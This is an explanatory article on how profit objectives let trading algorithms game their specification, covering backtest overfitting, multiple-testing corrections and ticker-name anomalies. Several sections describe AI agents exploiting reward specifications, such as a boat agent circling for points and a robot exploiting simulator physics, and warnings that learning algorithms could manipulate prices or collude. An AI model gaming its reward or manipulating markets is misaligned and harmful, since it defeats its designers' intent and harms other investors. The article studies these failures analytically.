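# Specification gaming by trading algorithms: how a profit objective rewards spurious and harmful strategies

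## What a profit objective rewards and what it leaves out

A trading algorithm is a program that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market, when, and at what price. Some follow rules that a person wrote. Others learn their rules from data, and a designer has to supply a score that the learning procedure tries to raise. The obvious choice is a profit objective, a score that depends only on how much money a strategy makes. It is easy to compute and close to what a trading firm wants, but it leaves out how the strategy made the money. An algorithm can score well by finding shares that the market has mispriced, by relying on a coincidence in old price records, or by placing orders that push prices to its advantage. AI researchers call the unwanted cases specification gaming. Economists and regulators have long studied much of the same behaviour under names such as overfitting and market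 manipulation.

### Positions, orders and scores

A trader who buys shares holds a long position and gains when the price rises. A trader with a short position gains when the price falls, having borrowed shares and sold them with the aim of buying them back later for less and returning them to the lender. Someone who shorts 100 shares at £10 and buys them back at £8 makes £200, less the borrowing fee. If the price rises before they buy the shares back, they lose money.

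A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against waiting limit orders. The order book lists those waiting orders with their prices and quantities. Suppose the book for a share contains offers to sell 300 shares at £10.02 and 500 at £10.05. A market order to buy 500 takes all 300 shares at £10.02 and 200 at £10.05, for an average of £10.032, and the lowest offer rises to £10.05. This change in price caused by a trader's own orders is called price impact. The temporary part of it reverses as other sellers place new offers. Limit orders can also move prices before they trade, because other traders see them and infer demand or supply. Spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution, exploits that inference.

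Before risking money, a firm will usually run a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned on past data. The program applies the strategy's rule at each point in the data, adds up the gains and losses, and subtracts estimated costs. The result depends on assumptions, such as that the strategy's orders would have gone through at the recorded prices without moving them. A more demanding check runs the strategy out of sample, on data not used to choose or fit it.

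A strategy can earn high returns by taking large risks, so firms often compare strategies by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If safe government bills pay 4% a year, a strategy that averages 10% a year with a standard deviation of 12% has a ratio of 0.5. One that averages 7% with a standard deviation of 3% has a ratio of 1, and most firms would prefer it.

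Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an agent adjusts its actions to raise a numerical reward. In trading, the agent receives a description of the market and of its own holdings, chooses an order or chooses to wait, and then receives a reward equal to the change in the value of its account. If it holds q shares (a negative number for a short position) while the price moves from p to p′, and trading costs it c, then the reward is

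r = q × (p′ − p) − c

The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Over many rounds, training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), many trading strategies rest on a model that predicts a price, with further layers for risk and time horizon, and such models generally learn by minimising the squared error of their predictions. Profit becomes the objective later, when the firm compares backtests to decide which strategy to trade, for example by keeping the most profitable of fifty.

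### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, describes behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In the video game Coast Runners, an agent was meant to finish a boat race quickly, and its designers gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

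The boat agent's learning procedure worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues stress that its result should count as a success if the only question is whether an algorithm can maximise a given score. It is a failure if the designer wanted the boat to finish the race. They also expect the problem to grow as learners become more skilled. When the specification is slightly wrong, a very good learner may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one stays closer to what the designer meant.

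Surprise is a poor guide to whether a solution is bad. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with an excellent 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The essay places that move on the same spectrum as the unwanted tricks and acknowledges having no objective way to distinguish between them. The difficulty is acute for trading firms, because a strategy that nobody can explain may or may not be a real discovery, and its profits to date look the same either way.

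### Equal profits get equal scores

Write π for a policy and r₁, r₂, … r_T for the profits it makes in each period. The profit objective is the expected sum:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

If two policies, A and B, have the same probability distribution of total profit, then J(A) = J(B), because an expected value depends only on the distribution. This holds whatever A and B do, even if they trade in different markets, on different information, with opposite effects on everyone else.

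An example makes the equality concrete. An analyst studies a company's accounts and concludes that its shares, now at £10, are worth £12. She buys 50,000. Six times in ten her analysis proves right, the price rises to £12 when the company reports its results, and she earns £100,000. Otherwise the price slips to £9 and she loses £50,000. A second trader knows nothing about the company. He buys 50,000 shares at £10 and puts about a false story of a takeover. Six times in ten other investors believe it, he sells to them at £12, and the price then falls back to £10. Otherwise the story flops, the price slips to £9, and he sells at a loss of £50,000. For both of them

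J = 0.6 × £100,000 − 0.4 × £50,000 = £40,000

The analyst's profit, like the trader's, came at other people's expense, because the people who sold to her at £10 missed a gain of £100,000 between them. The two cases differ partly because the trader deceived his buyers and partly in their effect on the price. Her buying helps to bring the price nearer to what the company is worth, which is useful to anyone who later invests in it or lends to it. His story drives the price away from that value and leaves his buyers with shares worth £2 less than they paid. None of this appears in r, so the profit objective would rank the false story first if it earned one pound more on average than the analysis.

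Refining the score changes little if profits are still its only input. The Sharpe ratio accounts for how much returns vary, but two policies that produce the same pattern of returns on the same capital have the same Sharpe ratio. The same holds for a limit on the largest loss. To score the analyst above the trader, a designer has to add another input, such as a record of which orders the policy cancelled, an estimate of how it affected the price, or an explanation, checkable without reference to its profits, of why the strategy should make money. A fine would also separate their scores, provided that it is deducted from the profits on which the algorithm trains.

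The training procedure has no other source for this distinction. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning techniques, the simplest version runs the policy for a while, adds up the profit, and then makes the actions the policy took more likely in proportion to that profit. If an order based on sound analysis and an order that misled other traders are followed by the same profit, training reinforces both equally.

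Employers have always had a version of this problem with people. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a November 2026 speech by Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall argued that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that neither delegation nor misalignment between a principal and an agent is new. He emphasized governance, transparency and accountability, and did not ask for new regulations. The comparison with people holds only in part, because a human trader on a profit bonus also knows that fraud is a crime, cares about a career, and can answer a manager's questions. Training an algorithm on profit alone provides none of these other checks.

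A profit objective gives no preference to an honest strategy over a dishonest one when both earn the same profit, but whether a learner ever finds the dishonest one depends on what it can do and where it learns. A program that adjusts a small portfolio once a month has little chance to mislead anybody. An algorithm also cannot learn to mislead other traders from a plain replay of past prices, because recorded prices do not respond to its orders. It needs a live market, or a simulation in which other traders react.

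### The measurement gap and the purpose gap

A high score can disappoint in two separate ways. Let Ĵ stand for the profit that a strategy showed in its backtest, J for the profit it can expect in future, and V for its worth to the people whom the designer meant it to serve, after a deduction for any harm. Then

Ĵ − V = (Ĵ − J) + (J − V)

The term Ĵ − J is the measurement gap, the difference between measured profit and future profit. It arises when the backtest counts trades that nobody could have made, or when the strategy relies on a spurious pattern, a regularity that arose by chance or from a flaw in the data and will not persist. The term J − V is the purpose gap, the difference between real profit and what the firm or the public wanted. If a strategy made £1 million in its backtest, has an expected live profit of £700,000, and does £900,000 of damage, then the measurement gap is £300,000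 and the purpose gap is £900,000, which makes the strategy's value −£200,000. Few harms can be priced this exactly, but the calculation keeps the two errors separate.

Spurious strategies need to be distinguished from harmful ones because a remedy for one can do nothing about the other. A test on fresh data will often expose a strategy that profited by coincidence. A strategy that makes money by manipulating prices may easily pass the same test, since its profits are real and may well continue. Passing can even increase the harm by persuading a firm to put more money behind the strategy.

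The Bank of England's concerns about advanced trading models are mostly about purpose. It warned that such models might learn that market stress increases their opportunities for profit, and then act to make stress more likely. It added that manipulation or collusion might emerge without the human manager intending it or being aware of it. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, similarly warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Neither the Bank nor Barr reported a case of this happening.

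The purpose gap is also wider in markets because a trading algorithm's orders move the prices that determine its reward. The boat agent could not change how many points a green block was worth. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect its task specification, and that this assumption fails for agents that act in the real world.

A harmful strategy counts as specification gaming only if it fails to do what the designer wanted, and a firm may privately be content with a strategy that harms other people. In that case the algorithm has done what the firm wanted, and the conflict is between the firm and the public. Many harmful strategies also hurt the firm, through fines, lost clients or losses when the scheme breaks down, but some do not. Better engineering can help mainly when the firm wants to stay honest.

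### The overfitting objection

A statistician might object that the measurement gap is just overfitting, in which a model follows its training data too closely and then does badly on new data. The Bank of England describes the trading version in a footnote, where an overfitted model performs well in backtesting but less well in live use. On this view, no gaming has occurred. The designer wants future profit, the backtest is a noisy estimate of it, and the estimate came out too high. If every bad estimate counts as specification gaming, the term covers most errors in machine learning without explaining them.

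Future profit is not available during training, so the search for a trading strategy maximises profit in a backtest. Where the two differ, the search selects strategies by their backtest profit. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in the task specification, along with the reward, and they count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting its designers' false assumption about the simulator's physics. A backtest is a market simulator and also contains false assumptions. For example, if it lets a strategy buy at a closing price that the strategy also uses to decide whether to buy, the search will tend to find strategies that depend on this impossible trade.

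The reply works well for flawed tests and less well for chance, because more data of the same kind would correct only the errors due to chance. If the backtest is an accurate simulation and a strategy looked good because of a lucky run, the luck averages out over a long enough record, and measured profit approaches true profit. The objection holds in this case, because the specification was sound and the sample was too small, which is what statisticians mean by overfitting. But a backtest that allows impossible trades will overstate profits however long the record is.

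Even for chance patterns, the objection that this is overfitting rather than specification gaming is weaker in finance than elsewhere. Price history is limited, while a computer can test a million more strategies against it in a day. A designer who keeps the strategy with the highest backtest, without adjusting for the number tried, has chosen a score that rewards luck more than other scores would, and the choice of score is part of the specification. A strategy that relied on a real pattern until the market changed did not game the specification, and it may not have overfitted either.

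### How far learning algorithms trade today

Learning algorithms are common in trading, but algorithms that trade autonomously appear to be rare. The Bank of England reported in April 2025 that firms trading by algorithm in highly liquid markets already used established techniques, such as decision trees, to improve the predictions behind their strategies. Drawing on conversations with market contacts, it also reported that principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and systematic hedge funds had moved over several decades from standard statistics towards tree-based models and neural networks, mostly built in-house. No single technique generally outperformed the others, or even the older strategies. Firms that used the newer models ran them largely as rules-based systems with human involvement.

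The Bank wrote that autonomous AI-based trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production", although firms were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement. Scarce data limited their use, because a model that decides what to trade, when and how much, while other participants adapt, needs far more high-quality examples than one that only predicts a price. Neural networks can also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

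Newer evidence supports this. The Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority, on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures. AI was used by 86% of the 196 responding firms. Among the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Some 46% had systems that could execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which would be about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, even counting plans for the coming year.

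The 9% does not measure how much trading depends on learned models. The respondents included banks and insurers as well as investment firms, and Legal 500 notes that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. The number of firms is also a poor guide to the number of trades. The ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. A survey question about agents may also miss learned price models inside older automated trading systems, where much of the learning in trading has taken place.

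Reports from the trading desks are consistent with the survey. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report of 13 November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. A week later, St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) reported that traders, who have an interest in the answer, expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% already used agentic AI and another 25% were running pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. The uses included some trading-related activities, with varying degrees of autonomy and human involvement.

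Human approval offers some protection against the purpose gap, because a person who reviews an algorithm's orders can stop a pattern that looks abusive. But the Bank of England warned that risk managers may not understand why a neural network took the positions it did. Approval offers much less protection against the measurement gap, because the person who signs off a strategy usually relies on its backtest. If the backtest is wrong, the approval is based on the same error.

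## How a search for profit selects meaningless company attributes

A backtest can badly overstate a strategy's profits even when its data are clean and its arithmetic is right. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) describes a strategy that buys some shares on the New York Stock Exchange and shorts others. Its rule came from data for 1963 to 1988, and the strategy did even better out of sample, from 1989 to 2015. Its alpha, the return not explained by its exposure to the market and other common factors, was nearly 6% a year. The strategy gained nearly 50% during the financial crisis. It replaced less than 10% of its holdings a year, so trading costs should have been negligible.

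The strategy buys shares in every company whose ticker symbol, the short code that identifies a share on an exchange, has S as its third letter, and shorts those whose ticker has U as its third letter.

Arnott and colleagues found this rule by trying every combination of the first three letters of companies' ticker symbols. With 26 letters and three positions, there are 78 groups of companies. Buying one group and shorting another gives 78 × 77 = 6,006 possible rules. Investors do sometimes react to a company's name, but nobody has a reason to expect an S or U in third place to affect returns. A person who knows what a ticker symbol is would reject the rule on sight, but a profit objective contains no information about what its inputs mean, so third letters enter the calculation in the same way as earnings.

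The good result after 1988 is the more troubling part, because testing on fresh data is the standard defence against coincidence. If all 6,006 rules were worthless and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly profitable in any one period, about 150 would pass in the first period and about four of those would pass again in the second. Overlap between the rules does not change these averages, provided that luck in one period does not carry over to the next. Someone who took only the best rule from the first period and tested it once would have a one in forty chance of being fooled, but someone who worked down the list until a rule passed both tests would probably find one.

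### The best of many worthless rules

A trading rule is worthless if its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its backtest will still show a nonzero ratio, because any finite record contains luck. Over y years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule has a standard error of about 1/√y, which is 0.32 for ten years. More frequent trading does not shrink this error, so it is as large for ten years of daily returns as for ten years of monthly returns.

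A worthless rule has a 2.5% chance of showing a ratio above 0.62 over ten years. Among 78 independent worthless rules, the chance that none does is 0.975⁷⁸, or about 14%. So there is about an 86% chance that at least one rule looks good by the usual standard, and a search for the highest profit will find it.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for how good the winner will look. If N rules are independent and all worthless, the expected value of the highest measured ratio is

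E[best] ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − g) Z(1 − 1/N) + g Z(1 − 1/(N e))]

Here Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, g is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Z(1 − 1/N) is the level that, on average, one worthless rule in N will beat. The expected best is a little higher, because the luckiest rule is sometimes far above that level but seldom far below it. The term with e corrects for this. For 78 rules, the two Z values are 2.23 and 2.60, and the bracket equals 2.44. Multiplying by 0.32 gives an expected best ratio of about 0.77 over ten years. For a million rules, the expected best ratio over the same period is about 1.5.

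| Independent worthless rules tried | Expected best ratio, 5 years of data | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 78 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 1.54 | 0.69 |

The winner's ratio rises fastest over the first attempts. Going from 78 rules to a million multiplies the search nearly 13,000 times but only doubles the ratio. Avoiding enormous searches therefore doesn't protect a firm, because a few dozen attempts over a short record are enough to make a worthless strategy look good. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher should try no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy. Beyond that, the best worthless version will on average show a ratio of 1, high enough that many firms would gladly trade it. With two years of data, the limit is seven.

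The winner's expected Sharpe ratio on new data is still zero. Bailey and colleagues simulated this with random walks, series in which every step is random. They split each walk in half and picked the walk with the best first half. The first halves of the chosen walks had Sharpe ratios between 1.2 and 2.6, while the second halves had ratios from about −1.5 to 1.5, centred on zero.

They then changed the simulation so that later movements tended to undo earlier ones. The relationship turned negative, with the best first halves leading to the worst second halves. They argue that crowded trades, market corrections and economic cycles produce similar reversals in practice, so an overfitted strategy will tend to lose money, whereas under pure chance it would break even before costs. That conclusion holds only if the strategy's own returns reverse in this way, which the simulation assumed.

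### Overlapping rules

The formula assumes that the rules are independent, but real rules overlap. Two ticker strategies that both short the U companies will gain and lose together much of the time, and testing a thousand near-copies of one rule is hardly more likely to produce a lucky result than testing that rule alone. The formula should therefore use the effective number of independent trials, which is usually far smaller than the number of backtests.

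In another example, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random, about four years' worth, and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations of the business day on which to enter, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to exit, and whether to go long or short. The best rule entered on the 11th business day of the month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Although the prices contained no pattern, a test designed for a single rule gave a probability of under 1% that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

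For 8,800 independent rules and four years of data, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which is what about 100 independent rules would produce. Most of the 8,800 backtests repeated one another, because entering on the 11th day and holding for four days is nearly the same trade as entering on the 12th and holding for three. One simulation can't give a precise estimate of the effective number of independent rules, but even 100 was enough to produce a convincing seasonal effect where none existed.

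### Learners that search without counting

A researcher who tries 78 rules one after another can record how many they tried. This is harder with a flexible learning algorithm, which does the same kind of search, often much more thoroughly, within a single training run.

Suppose the algorithm can combine the 78 independent worthless rules, giving each a positive or negative weight, and picks the weights with the highest Sharpe ratio over ten years. For independent rules, the squared Sharpe ratio of the best combination is roughly the sum of the rules' individual squared ratios. Each worthless rule has an average squared ratio of 1/10 over ten years, so the sum is 7.8 and the combination has a measured ratio of about 2.8, compared with 0.77 for the single best rule. The combination's true ratio is still zero, and the firm's research record lists one fitted model.

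Decision trees raise the same problem. A tree sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the third letter is S. At each branch, the training procedure compares every available question and keeps the one that best fits past data. With 78 letter questions and three levels of branching, the procedure makes 536 comparisons and ends with one of about 15 trillion possible trees. Neither figure is the right N for the formula. 15 trillion is too high because the procedure did not backtest every possible tree, and 536 is too low because each branch builds on the luckiest choice above it. Trials are even harder to count for a neural network, since training adjusts thousands of weights in small steps and every setting of the weights is a different trading rule.

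The standard safeguard in machine learning is cross-validation, which fits a model on part of the data, scores it on another part, and repeats with the parts swapped. This works well when data are plentiful, but Arnott and colleagues put the high-quality record for US shares at about 55 years, or fewer than 700 monthly observations. They quote a researcher who called tuning ten settings by cross-validation on 50 years of returns "a terrible idea". Choosing the settings with the best validation score is another search for a maximum, so part of the winning score is again luck. The same happens when a researcher sees a model fail on held-out data, modifies it and tests it on those data again. Penalties on large weights or deep trees limit how closely a model can fit chance patterns, but designers commonly set the strength of the penalty by comparing scores too.

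Language models can extend the search to any rule that a person could put into words or code. A model can propose a trading signal, write the program that calculates it, run a backtest, and revise the signal based on the result. Every revision made after seeing a backtest is another trial, even if the person who approves the strategy sees only the last version. In one respect, such a system is easier to audit than a human researcher, because the program that runs the backtests can store every one of them. But this log leaves out any selection that happened before the first backtest. A language model's training text describes strategies that worked and how markets moved, so its first proposal may already be the winner of an earlier search over the same years. Arnott and colleagues argue that human researchers have a similar problem, because they have lived through the period they hold back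 for testing, and that live trading is the only true out-of-sample test.

### Raising the threshold

If luck raises the best result by a predictable amount, a firm can raise the result it requires to compensate. Statisticians usually state the requirement as a t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. For a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 0.77 over ten years gives a t-statistic of 2.4. By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant. A worthless rule passes that test one time in twenty, which is tolerable when testing a single rule, but anyone who tests twenty worthless rules should expect about one to pass by luck.

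Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, worked out how far researchers should raise this threshold. They examined 316 factors, characteristics that are supposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. They calculated a threshold for each year from the first tests in 1967 onwards, raising it as the number of tests grew. They concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 over ten years of data. They also argued that most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false.

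To set such a threshold, they needed to know how many factors researchers had tested, including unpublished failures, and how far the tests overlapped. Their method allows for both, but it has to estimate the unpublished failures. The threshold of 3.0 also reflects the number of tests finance researchers had run by then. By the formula above, the best of about 400 independent worthless rules will reach 3.0 on average, and the best of a million will reach 4.9. A threshold of 3.0 therefore gives little protection to a firm whose computer tests a million rules overnight.

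The deflated Sharpe ratio adjusts for one particular search. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, start from the expected best ratio among N worthless rules and calculate how confidently the observed ratio exceeds it:

DSR = Φ( (S − S₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − aS + (k − 1)S²/4) )

S is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. S₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone. It equals the same bracket as before, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the rules tried. Skewness, a, measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis, k, measures how often extreme returns occur. A strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally takes a huge loss has negative skewness, which lowers the result.

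Suppose a strategy has ten years of monthly, normally distributed returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. The deflated ratio for these same returns depends on how many rules the firm tried. If it tried no other rule, S₀ is zero and the deflated ratio is 0.999, so luck is a poor explanation. If the strategy was the best of 78 independent rules whose results varied only by chance, the deflated ratio is 0.76, well below the 0.95 that statisticians usually require. If it was the best of a million such rules, the deflated ratio is 0.05.

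The calculation therefore requires an honest record of every backtest, which outsiders rarely have, to work out the effective number of trials and the spread of their results. Bailey and colleagues compare leaving out the failures to a fraud that an investment manager could carry out by e-mail. The manager sends 10,240 people a forecast of next month's market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each month he writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, and divides them in the same way. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. A fund manager who presents one successful backtest and leaves out the rest puts clients in much the same position, even if the manager believes in the strategy.

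Even a firm that records every test it runs can be misled, because its records omit tests run by other firms. If twenty firms each test one worthless rule on the same price history, each can truthfully report a single trial, so the deflated Sharpe ratio makes no correction for multiple trials. One of the twenty rules will probably look significant, and the firm that tested it will start trading. A field-wide threshold like that of Harvey and colleagues is meant to account for this, but setting one requires guessing what other people tried.

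Higher thresholds also reject strategies that work. Arnott and colleagues point out that anyone can eliminate false positives by rejecting everything. Harvey and Liu's *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) proposes setting the threshold by the relative costs of accepting a strategy that doesn't work and rejecting one that does, and concludes that current methods lack the power to detect fund managers who outperform. A firm can reasonably choose a lower threshold if it can try a strategy with little money and stop quickly.

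### Two million strategies from company accounts

In *Anomalies and False Rejections*, Chordia, Goyal and Saretto (2020) searched over two million strategies built from financial data, a more plausible source than ticker letters. According to a preliminary draft of the study, *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2018), they started with 156 variables for US companies from 1972 to 2015, most of them items from company accounts. They used the level and growth rate of each variable, every ratio of two variables or two growth rates, and every ratio of the difference between two variables to a third. This produced 2,385,778 signals.

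For each signal, they ranked the shares at the end of each June, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. They measured the alpha of that portfolio after allowing for six known factors. They also used a separate regression to test whether the signal helped predict returns across all the shares, including those in the middle of the ranking. After correction for the number of tests, their thresholds were 3.8 for the alpha and 3.4 for the regression, both higher than the 3.0 of Harvey and colleagues.

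The researchers also estimated the proportion of apparent discoveries that are false, which fell from over 90% in the 2018 draft to 45.3% in the 2019 working paper. The draft's estimate used all the machine-generated strategies. About 30% of them had an alpha that passed the conventional threshold of 1.96, but only 2.67% passed the higher one, and the draft attributed the difference to luck. That probably overstates the problem, because a real but modest effect can also fail a strict test. For the 2019 estimate, the researchers used evidence on which strategies survive publication to work out what a human researcher might plausibly have studied.

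The collection behind the earlier figure is the closer comparison for an algorithm that tries every combination of its inputs, though the draft's estimate is rough. The collection contains some evidence of real patterns, since about 30% of its strategies passed 1.96, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone. The 5% is a loose guide because strategies built from the same few items succeed and fail together.

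Arnott and colleagues report that 17 strategies passed the statistical and economic tests in an earlier version of the study. One of them ranks companies by long-term debt issuance minus redeemable preferred stock, divided by the minimum rent the company has committed to pay four years ahead. Its statistical significance is high even by the standard corrected for the number of trials. In *p-Hacking* (2017), Chordia and colleagues acknowledged that the surviving strategies had no theoretical basis. The correction removes most lucky rules, but it cannot show whether the rent ratio is a discovery or one of the lucky rules that remain.

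### How published predictors decay

Published trading rules have had more scrutiny than random combinations of accounting items, and their later returns are a check on how much of their original profit was real. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. They compared each variable's returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

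Returns were on average 26% lower in the gap than in the original study, and 58% lower after publication. The researchers who found the predictors had not used data from the gap, and most traders had not yet read about them, so the 26% fall mainly reflects statistical bias. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, since other causes may have contributed. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who read the research and competed the profit away. Returns fell less in shares that are illiquid or carry a lot of company-specific risk, which fits this explanation because those shares are harder for competitors to trade.

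If at most a quarter of the average return was bias, the claim that most findings are false looks too strong. Chen and Zimmermann (2018) estimate an even smaller bias in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. They studied 156 portfolios based on published predictors and found that correcting for publication bias reduces estimated returns by only 12%. They argue that returns differ too much between predictors for noise to be the main source. They also calculate that predictors that can survive journal review need a t-statistic of only 1.8, which is below the usual cutoff and far below 3.0.

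These studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. The average return of a group of predictors can hold up fairly well even if many of them are worthless, particularly if the real ones earn more. But the low estimates apply to predictors that researchers thought worth proposing and referees accepted. Nobody filtered the ticker rules that way, and a learner trained on raw data doesn't apply such a filter unless its designer builds one in. A firm that cites the 12% in support of a machine-generated strategy is relying on an estimate from a different population of predictors.

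Competition and bias are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because both appear as a strategy that used to make money and no longer does. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the investment firm CFM, looks for characteristics known in advance that predict the drop. Publication year alone explains 30% of the variation between factors in how far their Sharpe ratios fell, and the fall grows by five percentage points with each later year. Either cause could explain this, since later researchers faced more competition and had also run more tests. The other important predictors, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, are directly related to overfitting.

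A trading firm can avoid some of the competition that follows publication by keeping its signals secret. But secrecy does not reduce the statistical bias, and it prevents outside researchers from testing the signals, which might have shown that a signal was worthless before the firm's clients found out.

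## When an unexplained pattern is real, and whether demanding a reason helps

A firm that rejects every strategy that sounds as absurd as the ticker-letter rule will lose some good ones, because investors have at times reacted to a company's name strongly enough to move its share price. Many economists want researchers to explain why a strategy should make money before they test it, and to give an explanation that someone can check apart from the strategy's profits. The great success of one hedge fund counts against this requirement, as does a large experiment in which a computer did about as well without reasons as finance professors did with them.

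### Names that have moved prices

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% beyond what market movements would explain. The gain was similar however much business the company did on the internet, and it did not reverse afterwards. Cooper and other colleagues later found that shares in companies that dropped their dot-com names after the crash of 2000 also rose, by about 64% over 60 days. More recently, companies have added words such as "crypto", according to the University of Utah's Eccles School, where Cooper teaches.

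Investors can also react to the wrong company. The telephone company MCI Communications traded under the ticker MCIC, while the ticker MCI belonged to an unrelated investment fund. In *Massively Confused Investors Making Conspicuously Ignorant Choices* (2001), Michael Rashes found that the two securities' returns, trading volumes and volatility moved together over short periods, apparently because some people bought the fund when they meant to buy the telephone company. Most of the resulting price errors disappeared within several days.

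Alphabetical order has a milder effect. Jacobs and Hillert (2016), in *Alphabetic Bias, Investor Recognition, and Trading Behavior*, found that US shares near the top of an alphabetical list had about 5–15% more trading activity and liquidity than shares near the bottom. The difference was larger for less visible companies. Baer, Barry and Smith (2019), in *The Name Game*, summarise another study, which found that companies early in the alphabet also have higher valuations. That would not necessarily help a trader who buys their shares, because a lasting premium raises returns only while it is growing, and the trader may buy after it has stopped.

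The claim for memorable tickers is bolder because it concerns returns that continue for decades. Head, Smith and Wilson (2009) tracked 82 companies whose tickers were witty references to their business, such as LUV for Southwest Airlines, which first flew from Love Field. From 1984 to 2005, a portfolio of these shares beat the US market by 0.042 percentage points a day, or over ten percentage points a year before costs. The t-statistic was 2.66, which is conventionally significant but below the 3.0 that Harvey and colleagues recommend for new factors.

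Baer and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, followed the 22 surviving companies from 2006 to 2018. The portfolio again beat the market, by about 6.5 percentage points a year, and 19 of the 22 shares beat it individually. The t-statistic fell to 1.61. They also made a new list by narrowing about 13,000 Nasdaq tickers to 69 and asking 237 people to choose the cleverest. The 20 winners, led by PZZA for Papa John's Pizza, beat the market by about 4.6 percentage points a year. If clever tickers had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur about 35% of the time.

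### Why profits cannot settle the question

Baer and colleagues take these results as confirmation. The returns from 2006 to 2018 are consistent with the original effect, but also with no effect. The average daily advantage was 0.026 percentage points with a standard error of 0.016, which is about one standard error below the original estimate and 1.6 above zero. If the true advantage is 0.026, a firm that relied on profits to settle the question would need about 20 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2 and 45 years to reach 3.

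Choosing the tickers by survey can bias the sample toward successful companies, because people are more likely to recognise a joke about a company they have heard of, and to have heard of one that prospered. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may have influenced the survey, although most of the chosen companies were fairly obscure. Their comparison of compound returns, 13.2% a year for the original tickers against 4.9% for the market, also looks too favourable, because the market's average daily return in the same paper implies about 7% a year.

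In *Nifty Tickers*, a pseudonymous blogger, the Minister of Non-Predictive Studies (2007), ran an informal version of the test on the 1,000 large US companies in the Russell 1000 index at the start of 1997. Over the next ten years, the 20 with clever tickers returned 157% on average, compared with 132% for the whole index. The standard error was 33 percentage points, so the difference could easily be luck. The test is crude and has the same hindsight bias, but even a crude test should have detected an advantage of ten percentage points a year, which would have more than doubled the clever tickers' final value relative to the index.

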